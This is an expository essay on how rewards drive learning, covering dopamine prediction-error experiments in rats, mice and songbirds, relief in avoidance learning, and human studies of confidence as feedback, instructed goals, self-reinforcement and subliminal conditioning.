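In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner used electrical stimulation of the brain as a reward. They put thin electrodes into rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a weak current through its electrode. Pressing brought no food or water. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, pressed repeatedly, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters disconnected the current, the rats soon stopped. In a later experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, hungry rats had an hour a day to choose between a lever for food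 and a lever for stimulation, and some chose the stimulation until they starved.

The current reinforced lever pressing without meeting any bodily need, which is hard to reconcile with Hull's view that a reward reduces a drive. The current was also easy to observe, because the experimenters controlled it. But the experiment didn't show that food works through the same part of the brain, or that the rats felt anything pleasant. An electrode excites every nerve fibre near its tip, so Olds and Milner could not tell which cells produced the effect.

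Later researchers came to suspect that the neurons that release dopamine signal prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Recordings from monkeys fit this idea. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly, hardly responded to juice the monkey expected, and paused when expected juice failed to come.

### A burst in place of a surprise

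A recording can't show that the bursts cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this with the blocking effect that Kamin had reported. The procedure had three stages:

1. For about two weeks, a rat heard a 30-second sound, during which it could get sugar water by putting its head into a port.
2. For four days, a flashing light accompanied the same sound, and the sugar water was available as before.
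3. On the next day, the light came on alone, without sugar water, and the experimenters measured how much extra time the rat spent at the port.

Ordinary rats had learned little about the light, because the sound already predicted the sugar. Steinberg and colleagues then used rats in which a virus had made only the dopamine neurons sensitive to light. In the second stage, an optical fibre delivered light pulses to these neurons for one second whenever the rat got sugar water, so they fired as if the sugar were a surprise. When these rats first saw the flashing light alone, they spent more time at the port than two control groups. One control group got the same pulses but had no light-sensitive neurons, while the other had light-sensitive neurons but got the pulses between trials. Extra dopamine between trials did not teach the rats about the light, which shows that the timing mattered. The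 effect was short-lived in the test, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance when averaged over all three presentations of the light.

In further tests, rats that expected sugar got plain water or nothing. Rats that received the pulses at that moment kept visiting the port more than the controls did, and part of the difference lasted until the next day, when there were no pulses.

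The rats would also poke their noses into a hole to get the pulses, so the stimulation might only have made the sugar seem better. To check, the experimenters paired the stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water that rats liked equally. The rats didn't come to prefer that flavour. The stimulation had made them learn about a signal without noticeably raising the value of the reward, as one would expect if it acted as an error that corrects predictions.

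This is good evidence that the brain's learning process receives the dopamine signal the way a learning rule receives a reward. Mice also seem to use the signal to improve their movements. In an experiment described by the Champalimaud Foundation (2023), a particular action triggered dopamine release, and the mice gradually narrowed their behaviour to that action. They improved the actions just before the release quickly and earlier ones more slowly, much as Thorndike would have expected.

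In a 2018 seminar abstract from McGill University, the neuroscientist Peter Shizgal announced findings on brain self-stimulation that he thought were hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine bursts cause learning by acting as prediction errors.

### A bird that hears mistakes it did not make

In these experiments, the experimenter still supplied either the reward or the stimulation. Nobody gives a songbird anything for singing accurately, so if the bird's dopamine tracks how accurately it sings, its own brain must be judging the song.

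In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues made 26 zebra finches hear mistakes in their songs that they had not made. Each time a bird sang a chosen syllable, a computer had slightly less than a 50% chance of playing a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it. The snippet was as loud as ordinary song, and was either a piece of one of the bird's own syllables, in the wrong place, or a synthetic sound that resembled its song.

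The experimenters recorded 125 neurons in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine cells, and 17 of them responded to the distortion. The firing of these 17 fell by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable. When the computer left the syllable alone, their firing rose by an average of 77 per cent just after the point where the distortion would have come. The experimenters confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons sent fibres to Area X, a region that finches need to learn song, and 13 of those 14 were among the 17 that responded.

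Ten birds then sang with two target syllables. The computer distorted one about half of the time and the other about a fifth of the time. If we score a clean syllable as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect about 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second:

| | Distorted half of the time | Distorted a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error after a clean syllable | +0.5 | +0.2 |
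| Measured rise in firing | 67% | 22% |
| Prediction error after a distorted syllable | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Measured fall in firing | 59% | 63% |

The rises fit the prediction well, but the falls should have been clearly larger for the second syllable. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that dopamine neurons in animals working for food show the same mismatch. A neuron's firing rate can't drop below zero, which limits any fall, but a fall of about 60 per cent leaves some room for a larger one.

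The snippet affected the neurons only while the bird was singing. When the experimenters played the birds recordings of their own song, the same neurons responded no differently to the distorted and undistorted versions, which suggests that they were not simply reacting to an unpleasant noise. When the computer distorted only the high or only the low versions of a syllable, four birds learned to shift their pitch away from the distorted versions.

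This hidden reward does poorly on Meehl's test, that a reinforcer from one situation should work in another. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that finches avoided a perch where a strobe light flashed, but the flashes did not make them change their song. Bursts of noise did make them change their song but, if anything, made a perch more attractive. So the answer to Premack's question, "With respect to what Rs?", may be that an accurate sound rewards singing and very little else.

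In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023) gave young males two keys, one more likely to play their father's song and the other more likely to play a familiar neighbour's. The birds preferred their father's song early in learning, and this preference predicted how well they later learned it. Key pressing and singing are different behaviours, so the preference is independent evidence that hearing the father's song is rewarding. It doesn't show that a bird is rewarded when its own song becomes more like its father's.

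### Young birds practising alone

The birds in Gadagkar's experiment were adults, and the computer introduced the mistakes. Two 2025 studies in *Nature* recorded dopamine in young finches that were still learning and made their own mistakes.

In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) studied six male zebra finches. Their parents raised them until they were about 47 days old, by which time a finch has normally memorised an adult's song, and each bird then lived in isolation. A virus made cells in Area X glow more brightly when dopamine was present, and an optical fibre picked up the glow from day 61 to day 100. Their song usually settles at about day 90.

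To measure how good each attempt was, the experimenters described every attempt at each of 25 syllables by 124 acoustic measurements and calculated its distance from the version that the same bird sang as an adult. They then compared this distance with the average for the previous 11 attempts. If a bird's last 11 attempts were on average 20 units from its adult version, an attempt at 17 units would count as good, though a week later it might count as poor.

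Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. The change came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. The signal was higher when the current attempt was good and lower when the bird's recent attempts had been good. This effect of earlier attempts suggests a prediction error, because a comparison with a fixed standard would have ignored them.

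The recordings also gave some indication of how the song would change next. In each block of 150 attempts, the experimenters identified the change in sound that went with the most dopamine. Over the next 600 attempts on the same day, the song tended to shift in that direction.

Judging attempts by the song a bird ends up singing can mislead. If dopamine strengthened syllables for reasons unrelated to the song the bird had heard, its song would drift towards whichever versions came with dopamine, and those versions would look like good attempts in hindsight. Kasdin and colleagues report one finding that counts against this possibility. When a bird was adding a sound from the adult's syllable to its own, attempts that contained the sound came with more dopamine than those that didn't.

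Vikram Gadagkar, who led the work, said in the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025) that it was the first demonstration that learning natural behaviours is "an internally motivated process mediated by dopamine". The paper is more cautious in one place, where it calls the data consistent with a causal role and says that researchers still have to raise or suppress dopamine during particular syllables in young birds. *A common neural circuit mechanism for internally guided and externally reinforced forms* (Hisey, Kearney and Mooney, 2018) reports a similar experiment in adult finches, in which activating the dopamine fibres in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch led it to sing that syllable higher.

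The other paper, *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025), also found that dopamine tracked the quality of each attempt. The birds practised at will in individual soundproof rooms, according to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is* (2025). Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* reports that there were five birds and that their dopamine was raised whenever they sang, well or badly. Qi and colleagues traced part of this rise to neurons that help to control singing and act through acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. An experimenter who saw only the total dopamine might conclude that every attempt was a success, which is why Kasdin and colleagues had subtracted each day's average response.

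Qi and colleagues found that young birds need both dopamine and acetylcholine to learn their song, although only dopamine tracked the song's quality. Blocking dopamine gives stronger evidence than recording it, but it removes both the general rise during singing and the part that depends on quality, so it can't show which part drives learning. The acetylcholine result shows that a chemical can be necessary for learning without tracking how well the birds sing.

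(*Nature* has since corrected both papers. The *Author Correction* for Qi and colleagues concerns two graph panels in which a processing error had matched some syllable durations and loudness values with the wrong dopamine trace. There is also an *Author Correction* (2026) for Kasdin and colleagues, whose counts of syllables come from the original version.)

Nobody has yet found exactly where the bird compares its song with its memory. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) identified a candidate area that receives information about sound and sends fibres to the dopamine region. Its neurons responded to disruptive sounds during singing but not at other times, and damage to the area impaired learning. If the dopamine signal is a prediction error, it must be calculated from the reward itself, which is the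 match between song and memory, and researchers have still only inferred that match.

### Does relief release dopamine?

Relief should be easier to detect, because an experimenter knows when a shock was due but did not come. If the missing shock is better than the animal expected, the animal's dopamine should rise.

In 2012 Erik Oleson and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower part of the forebrain, while rats avoided shocks. A light came on two seconds before a series of shocks was due. A rat that pressed a lever in time avoided the shocks, and a rat that was too slow could still press to stop them. Either way, a safe period followed, marked by its own signal. Dopamine rose when the safe period began, after both avoidance and escape, which fits the idea that relief acts as a reward.

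Dopamine also changed when the warning light came on. It rose on trials when the rat went on to press in time, and fell on trials when it did not. This rise came before the press, so it can't be relief at having pressed. A practised rat may treat the light as a sign of coming safety. Dopamine may also help the rat start moving, in which case we learn little about reward from the rise.

In 2018 Ximena Salinas-Hernández and colleagues taught mice that a tone came before a shock, then played the tone without the shock. Some dopamine neurons fired more when the shock should have come. Suppressing dopamine neurons at that moment slowed the loss of fear, and exciting them sped it up. So the absence of an expected shock can produce a signal that drives learning. Because the mice had nothing to press or jump over, the experiment shows that this signal reduces fear, as the critic in the actor-critic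 model requires, but not that it strengthens an avoidance response.

Dopamine signals also depend on where in the brain they are recorded. In a 2025 study, Gabriela Lopez and colleagues recorded dopamine in two parts of the nucleus accumbens while mice learned to avoid a shock by crossing to another chamber during a five-second warning. Early in training, a shock lowered dopamine in the core and raised it in part of the surrounding shell. The two signals changed in different ways as the mice learned. If any rise in dopamine counted as a reward and any fall as a punishment, the same shock would be a reward in one region and a punishment in the other.

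A stricter test of relief would suppress dopamine only in the second or so after each successful response. If relief reinforces avoidance through dopamine, the animal should gradually stop avoiding. The experimenters should suppress dopamine at the warning instead in another group, to check that avoidance isn't dropping just because the animals have difficulty moving.

### What else dopamine could signal

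Huijeong Jeong and colleagues questioned the prediction-error account itself in 2022. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, they proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event to what came before it. If a bell rang just before nine of an animal's last ten meals, but before only one in ten random moments, the animal can conclude that the bell probably leads to meals, without having predicted any of them. In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

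The paper reports eight tests whose results fitted this theory and challenged the usual one. For example, mice received sugar at random times, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience. A simple prediction error does not explain this growth, because the first drop of sugar should be at least as surprising as the hundredth.

The dispute is still open. The news article *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports more recent evidence that favours prediction errors. Campbell and colleagues replaced water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in mice, which let them study how the circuit responds when the reward is only dopamine.

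Dopamine errors may also concern things of no value to the animal. Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, found that dopamine bursts help rats to learn that one neutral event predicts another. Dopamine could then help a rat in a maze with an empty food box, and a burst would not prove that a reward had occurred.

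Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues went further in 2025. Their mice heard sounds and went left or right depending on the pitch. In the tail of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, dopamine reflected how unexpected the mouse's own movement was, rather than how good the outcome was. We can write such an action prediction error as 1 minus the strength of the habit. If a mouse's tendency to go left at a high sound has a strength of 0.2, going left produces an error of 0.8, and the tendency grows. At a strength of 0.9 the error is only 0.1. The mouse becomes more likely to repeat what it has done before, whether or not it gained anything. (Something else must make it choose the correct side in the first place, and Greenstreet and colleagues give this job to ordinary reward errors elsewhere in the striatum.)

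This could explain some persistent avoidance. A dog that has jumped a hundred times might keep jumping because it usually jumps at the buzzer. Its dopamine could then reinforce the jumping even if the dog felt no relief.

Even a genuine error signal may not always affect learning. *Acetylcholine demixes heterogeneous dopamine signals for learning and moving* (2026) describes rats in a decision task. When dopamine came shortly after a dip in acetylcholine, it predicted the rats' behaviour on later trials. When it came before the dip, it had no detectable relation to learning. When it coincided with a burst of acetylcholine, it predicted how vigorously the rats would turn. Since all of these signals occurred in the same region, a recording of dopamine alone may not show whether it affected learning.

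The timing can change with practice too. In the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found that dopamine in finches shifted from later parts of the song towards its beginning as the song matured. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at the beginning, the adult song slowly deteriorated. A burst before the song can't be an evaluation of syllables the bird hasn't sung yet, but the bird still seems to need it to maintain its song.

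### Liking, wanting and learning

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that the word "reward" covers three things, which he calls liking, wanting and learning, and that it is a mistake to call dopamine a pleasure chemical, as newspapers often do.

Berridge measures liking by facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain would starve unless someone fed them, but they still licked their lips normally when given sugar. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein also studied rats that ate eagerly when a current ran through an electrode in the hypothalamus. The current did not make these rats show more enjoyment of sugar, and if anything, they looked as if they disliked it more. Rats that press a lever for a current may therefore want the stimulation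 without enjoying it much.

An animal can also want something it has learned to avoid. Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats backed away from the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. A stored value based on past squirts would still have been negative.

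For relief, the distinction means that a dopamine signal could teach a rat to press a lever without making it feel better, and that a rat could feel better without learning anything from the feeling. Berridge links liking more closely to the brain's own opioids, and the rats in Fernando's laboratory valued a safety sound more after hearing it on morphine. Opioids may matter for song too. *Reward Associated with Singing Behavior Correlates with Opioid-Related Gene Expression in the* describes a test of whether male starlings find singing pleasant. The experimenters recorded how much each bird sang, associated that period with a red or blue compartment, and later checked which colour the bird preferred. The preference correlated with opioid gene activity in part of the brain. This is evidence that singing itself feels good, which could keep a bird practising, but it doesn't show which notes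 the bird should change.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder used the teaching signal to explain what desire is. He argued that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that tends to drive the brain's reward signal, by which he meant a signal that causes learning. In his view, pleasure and the urge to act usually accompany a desire but are not the desire itself. On this theory, a finch whose dopamine rises when its song matches the one it remembers wants the match, even if it feels no pleasure.

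Chomsky complained that "reinforced by" was a vague substitute for "wants". Schroeder in effect accepts the substitution and tries to make it precise by saying which brain signal determines whether an animal wants something. That gives an observer a way to identify a desire before the animal acts on it. But the theory needs a way to choose among signals. If a mouse's dopamine rises because it unexpectedly went left, that doesn't mean it wanted to go left. Schroeder could reply that only signals about outcomes count, but he would then have to identify those signals without first deciding what the animal wants, or his definition would be circular.

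### When a recording counts as independent evidence

An experimenter can easily repeat the old circularity when interpreting brain recordings. Suppose a rat avoids a shock, and the experimenter searches recordings from several parts of its brain until finding one where activity rises after the response. Calling that rise "relief" explains no more than calling the response "reinforced". The experimenter has to choose the region, the moment and the direction of the change beforehand, preferably by testing how the same cells respond to something the animal is known to work for, such as sugar.

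The work on adult finches comes closest to measuring a reward inside the brain and showing that it drives learning. In Gadagkar's main experiment, most of the computer's distortions came at random, so the birds had nothing to correct and the experimenters could identify the error signal separately from any learning. Other experimenters then produced the dopamine themselves and changed the song. The recordings from young birds are at least as detailed, but when Kasdin and colleagues published, no one had yet manipulated dopamine on single syllables in these birds. For avoidance, researchers have a plausible signal when a shock fails to arrive, but less evidence that this signal strengthens the response.

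A flat dopamine recording is also hard to interpret, because prediction errors vanish when everything goes as expected. A practised animal could be getting a reward every time while its dopamine neurons hardly respond. To detect the reward, an experimenter has to disrupt it occasionally, as Gadagkar's computer did with the song, and see whether dopamine activity dips.

None of these measurements shows whether the animal noticed its reward. The finch's dopamine may rise a quarter of a second after a good syllable without the finch being aware that the syllable was good, and the finch can't report what it noticed.

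## Do people learn from rewards they generate themselves or do not notice?

People, unlike finches, can rate how sure they are of an answer, or tell an experimenter afterwards what they thought made a noise stop. Psychologists can therefore study whether a feeling that only the learner notices works as a reward, and whether a reward can change someone's behaviour without that person knowing how.

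### Confidence in place of feedback

People get better at fine visual judgements with practice, even if nobody tells them which answers were right. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, proposed that people use their own confidence in place of that feedback. Twenty-nine women judged which way faint striped patches in visual noise were tilted. Each patch appeared for a tenth of a second, tilted 20 degrees to one side or the other of a reference axis. The woman rated her confidence, then gave her answer, and got no feedback. A computer kept adjusting the contrast so that she was right about 80 per cent of the time, and the contrast she needed measured her skill.

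During training, that contrast fell from 8.6 to 7.7 per cent. In tests before and after, the women improved on the axis they had practised (vertical or horizontal) but not on the other, so getting used to the task can't explain the gain. The difference was still detectable ten weeks later.

To explain the improvement, Guggenmos and colleagues put confidence where a reward would normally go in a prediction error:

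confidence prediction error = confidence now − average confidence so far

Suppose a woman rates her confidence from 0 to 1, and her running average is 0.5. If she judges the next patch with a confidence of 0.8, the error is +0.3. If her average then moves halfway towards the new rating, it becomes 0.65, and a second judgement at 0.8 gives an error of only +0.15. In the model, a positive error strengthens the connections between the brain's tilt detectors and the decision she has just made, and a negative error weakens them, with the most active connections changing most.

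This can work only because confidence carries information about accuracy. The women were close to guessing when they felt least sure, and got better as their confidence rose. Suppose that 90 per cent of someone's confident judgements are right. Strengthening whatever produced them will strengthen a correct judgement nine times for every mistake. But the mistake gets strengthened too, by just as much. Someone who was usually wrong when confident would get worse with practice, and nothing in the procedure would tell them. (Programmers who reward a language model for its own confidence run the same risk.)

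While the women practised in a brain scanner, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives input from dopamine neurons, rose and fell with the confidence prediction error. Women with a stronger signal there tended to learn more. The correlation was 0.40 on the left side of the brain and 0.27 on the right, where it was not significant. With 29 people, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.7. The experimenters also didn't manipulate confidence, so a patch that happened to be clearly visible through the noise could have raised confidence and improved learning without the confidence causing the learning. Guggenmos and colleagues found that the striatal signal remained after accounting for the strength of the pattern in each patch, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. A better test would be to change people's confidence without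 changing their accuracy, and see whether their learning changes.

People may find learning something rewarding, rather than being right. In *Intrinsic monitoring of learning success facilitates memory encoding* (Ripollés et al., 2016), 36 people read pairs of sentences that ended in an invented word. In half of the pairs, both sentences fitted one meaning, which people could work out. In the other half they didn't, and the correct answer was that the word had no consistent meaning. Nobody got feedback. The midbrain, the ventral striatum and the hippocampus, which is important for memory, were more active when people worked out a meaning correctly than when they got it wrong. These areas showed no such difference between right and wrong answers for words without a consistent meaning. In two further experiments, the words that people still remembered a day or a week later were ones they had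 rated as more pleasant when they learned them. This fits the idea of an internal reward, though words that were easier to learn might be both more pleasant and easier to remember.

### When the winnings stay hidden

Each new patch gives the eye fresh evidence. Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, asked whether confidence also changes what people think things are worth when no new evidence arrives. They analysed data from 64 people who chose between pairs of unfamiliar symbols and rated their confidence in each choice. At first, a scratch card showed how many euros each choice had won. The card then stayed covered for 5 to 15 choices before the feedback returned. People knew that the hidden winnings would count towards their pay. The experimenters' computer recorded each hidden reward, but the person choosing could not notice it, and its size could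 not affect whatever process was changing their choices.

During the covered phase, people became more confident but no more accurate. They also tended to choose more consistently when the same pair came round again, although this fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). Ptasczynski and colleagues then compared six models of what happens to the value of a symbol when someone chooses it and sees no result. They used a score that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

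| Rank | What happens to the chosen symbol's value |
|---|---|
| 1 | It changes with confidence, relative to average confidence across all symbols |
| 2 | It changes with confidence, relative to average confidence for that symbol |
| 3 | Nothing, but people tend to repeat their previous choice |
| 4 | It rises by a fixed amount, however confident the choice was |
| 5 | Nothing |
| 6 | It falls, as if the choice had won nothing |

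The winning model's rule is

new value = old value + γ × confidence prediction error

where γ sets how strongly confidence affects value. It averaged about 8 in the fitted model.

The rule can easily reinforce a mistake. Suppose that symbol A pays 23 euros on average and symbol B pays 20. Single payments vary widely, so after a few lucky draws someone might believe that B is worth 24 and A only 20. The cards are now covered, and the person, whose average confidence is 0.5, chooses B with a confidence of 0.7. This gives an error of +0.2, which raises B's value by 1.6, to 25.6, so the person will choose B more confidently next time. If the card had shown a typical payment of 20 euros, a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 would have lowered B's value to 23.2.

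In the second-ranked model, this corrects itself as the person gets used to feeling confident, because each symbol has its own average, which catches up until the error disappears. In the winning model, one average covers all the symbols, so a favourite can keep producing positive errors as long as the other symbols keep the average down. Ptasczynski and colleagues had thought this model unlikely to win for that reason.

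Ptasczynski and colleagues are rightly cautious about the result, saying that the effects are either subtle or a false positive. People's own ratings of the symbols did not spread apart as predicted, except when the covered phase was longest. All the models in which choices strengthen themselves also predicted that accuracy would rise slightly, but it did not. The model comparison is the strongest evidence for a role of confidence in particular, because simpler forms of self-strengthening also make people more confident and more consistent.

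Leon Festinger's older theory of cognitive dissonance says that people come to like what they have chosen because dwelling on the merits of what they turned down is uncomfortable. This discomfort should be greatest after a hard choice, when confidence is low, so liking for the chosen option should increase most then. If confidence is the reward, liking should increase most after an easy choice. Comparing hard and easy choices could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

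### Rewards by instruction

A person can also be rewarded by something that meant nothing to them a few seconds earlier. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, showed people abstract images and told them which one was the goal. Getting that image substituted for winning points, and it activated brain areas that respond to ordinary rewards. The image acted as a reward only because people had been told it was the goal. It had never come with food, money or praise, so it was not a conditioned reinforcer in the usual sense.

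Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, repeated this with a different task. Students learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would have been correct 33 per cent of the time. In some blocks a correct press earned a point, and in others it produced the goal image. With points, they pressed the correct key 79 per cent of the time. With a new goal image on every trial, 90 students were correct 65 per cent of the time, and with the same goal image throughout, another 93 were correct 76 per cent of the time.

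If a goal image worked as a reward only because people held the goal in mind, they should learn less well when they have more goals to remember. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) varied the number of goal images in a block from one to four. Accuracy fell by about seven percentage points with each extra image, although people recognised the goal images just as well. In a second experiment, which kept the number of goal images constant, people learned better when a simple rule picked out the goals, such as "anything filled in", than when they had to remember each combination of shape, colour and filling.

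A simpler explanation is that people learn from the goal image that they pressed the right key, and they remember the key. That information need not be rewarding. However, the students who saw the same goal image throughout came to like it more than the other image, although they may have been giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. Meehl would have asked whether they would learn something new just to see the image again, preferably after being told that the game was over. I expect they would stop caring about it, and if they did, that would show that the reward depended entirely on the instruction.

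Many brain imaging studies raise the same question, because in most experiments on choice the option that best fits the person's goal is also the most rewarding one. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. Fit with the goal then explained choices and brain activity better than reward value did, although separate signals of expected reward were still detectable. Activity that looks like a response to reward may therefore sometimes reflect only that an option fits the person's goal.

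### Can people reinforce themselves?

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people regularly control their own behaviour by setting a standard and rewarding themselves when they meet it. In an experiment he published with Bernard Perloff in 1967, children turned a wheel to reach scores on a machine. Some chose their own target score and, whenever they reached it, took tokens they could exchange for prizes. They worked about as hard as children who got tokens from the experimenters on the same terms, and harder than children whose tokens did not depend on their work. Many of the children who chose their own targets set demanding ones, even though easy ones would have earned the same tokens.

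In 1975 the psychologist A. Charles Catania called self-reinforcement a myth. A student who promises herself a biscuit for every page she reads can still take one whenever she likes, whereas a pigeon that pecks for food can't get it any other way. Her reading earns a biscuit only if she keeps the promise, and the biscuit can't explain why she keeps it. If anything, it should reinforce taking biscuits without reading, which is faster. Catania thought that people like this student have learned to tell when their own work meets a standard, which is a real skill but not reinforcement.

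Bandura replied that people do hold back their own rewards, and that this has to be explained rather than defined away. They have learned standards from others, and they think less of themselves, or fear that others will, if they take what they haven't earned. This is surely true of the children, who had an adult's instructions to follow. But his reply concedes much of Catania's point, because it explains the behaviour by shame, self-respect and what other people might say, rather than by the biscuit.

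The deprivation rule leads to the same conclusion. Biscuits can reinforce reading only if the student gets fewer of them than she would freely eat. An experimenter can ensure this by locking the tin, but a student who rewards herself has to resist taking extra biscuits at every page, and her willingness to do so is what we wanted to explain.

Catania's objection doesn't easily apply to confidence. People can't decide to feel sure about the tilt of a faint patch the way they can decide to eat a biscuit, because the feeling depends on what they saw. Learners can therefore generate the reward themselves without being able to have it whenever they like. The same is true of relief, and of the satisfaction that Palmer's children get from sounding like an adult. The objection does apply when people make themselves feel successful by lowering their standards.

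### Four things a person can miss

When psychologists write that someone learned "without awareness", it matters what the person was unaware of. Imagine a waiter who gets bigger tips when he crouches beside the table to take an order, but only from customers who have just smiled at him. As the weeks go by he crouches more often. He might have missed any of these:

- the reward, if the tips go straight into his bank account and he never looks
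- the cue, if he doesn't notice the smiles
- the response, if he doesn't notice that he is crouching
- the rule, if he notices the smiles, the crouching and the tips but not that they go together

Most experiments on learning without awareness hide the cue, the response or the rule and leave the reward in full view.

In 1959 Ralph Hefferline, Bernard Keenan and Richard Harford put electrodes on people's skin and played them music overlaid with an unpleasant noise through headphones. A twitch of a muscle in the left thumb, much too small to see or feel, turned the noise off for 15 seconds. A twitch while the noise was off postponed its return, much as a lever press postponed the shock for Sidman's rats.

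In the experiment, a tiny twitch of the left thumb would stop the noise. People who believed that the experiment was about noise and bodily tension began to twitch more often, but afterwards they still thought they had had no control over the noise and were astonished to hear otherwise. The experimenters told another small group that some invisible response would stop the noise, and challenged them to find it. Two gave up looking. A third said he had found it, and described a routine of rowing with both hands, wriggling his ankles, shifting his jaw and breathing out. This group's twitches increased too. People who knew that the response was a tiny thumb twitch did worst, because they were so busy making deliberate twitches, all of them too big, that the small ones had little chance to occur.

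This experiment is an unusually clean demonstration that people can learn without noticing the response being rewarded, and therefore without noticing the rule. It shows less than people sometimes claim, because everybody heard the reward, which was the end of an unpleasant noise. The experiment does count against Skinner's remark that someone learning to wiggle their ears must "know" when the ears move, because people changed how often they twitched when a machine detected each twitch and delivered the consequence at once.

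### What the students knew about plural nouns

In work published in 1955, Joel Greenspoon gave students a reward they could hear, but didn't tell them what earned it. He asked them to say any words that came to mind, one at a time, for 50 minutes. For the first half of the session, he said "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. These students said more plural nouns than students who heard nothing. Hardly any of them could say what the "mmm-hmm" had been for, and Greenspoon left out the few who could. Many psychologists took this as proof that social approval shapes what we say without our knowledge, and dozens of similar experiments followed.

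Don Dulany suspected that the students had been following a different rule from Greenspoon's. For example, a student might say "diamonds", hear "mmm-hmm", and guess that she should stay on the subject. She continues with "rubies" and "pearls". Her guess is wrong, but following it produces plural nouns. If the experimenter then asks whether she noticed anything about plurals, she will honestly say no.

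Other critics thought that Greenspoon's few questions at the end had missed what people knew. In an experiment published in 1964, L. Douglas DeNike had students write down their thoughts about the experiment after every 25 words. Some wrote down the correct rule, and they began to say more of the approved words at about the same time. Students who never wrote it down showed no increase.

This seems to be evidence against learning without awareness, but it doesn't show that knowing the rule caused the change. People can notice that their behaviour has changed and then work out why, and notes taken every 25 words are too infrequent to show which came first. Asking people for their thoughts every few minutes also encourages them to look for a rule.

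Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer avoided these problems in 1969. They asked a graduate student to interview a man and to increase how often the man rubbed his chin, by nodding when he did it. The man was their accomplice, and he rubbed his chin when the student prompted him with one expression, such as "yeah", but not when the student used another. The student's choice of expressions changed without his noticing, although he knew about reinforcement and thought he was the one reinforcing the man. He had no reason to look for a rule in his own speech, so the change is hard to explain by a lucky wrong guess, though this is a single case.

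Two patients with severe amnesia learned from the results of their choices without being able to report what they had learned. In a 2005 study by Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire, they practised choosing the correct object from each of eight pairs. They needed many weeks, where healthy people needed a few sessions, but they eventually chose correctly most of the time. They couldn't say how they knew, and the experimenters had to explain the task again at each session. When the experimenters put all the objects together and asked the patients to pick out the correct ones, they failed. During training, though, they could see the objects and find out whether they had chosen correctly on every trial.

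Researchers also disagree about whether classical conditioning requires awareness. If a tone comes before a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone. Robert Clark and Larry Squire had argued that people can learn this without knowing that the tone predicts the puff, provided that the two overlap in time. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments that used the same procedure, and concludes that people need this knowledge even when the tone and puff overlap.

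### Cues too brief to see

Interviews can always miss something, so some experimenters have tried to make the cue invisible. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues flashed abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds, showing a scrambled pattern before and after each one to mask it. On every trial, a person could play safe or take a risk. Taking the risk won a pound after one symbol, lost a pound after another, and did neither after a third. The experimenters told people that the outcome depended on a hidden symbol and that they should trust their intuition.

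The 20 participants won an average of £7.50, whereas guessing would have earned them nothing on average. By the end, they chose correctly 63 per cent of the time. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they didn't recognise them but liked the winning ones better than the losing ones. Activity in the ventral striatum varied with the values and prediction errors that a standard learning model calculated.

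It is harder to establish whether the participants really saw nothing. In a separate test, they had to say whether two masked symbols were the same or different, and they were right 48 per cent of the time, which is chance. But the test was rather lenient for any one person, who could get 70 of 120 trials right (58 per cent) and still not differ significantly from chance. Pessiglione and colleagues also scanned two people who could describe parts of the symbols, and rightly excluded them. These two won unusually large sums, which shows how much a glimpse helps in this task.

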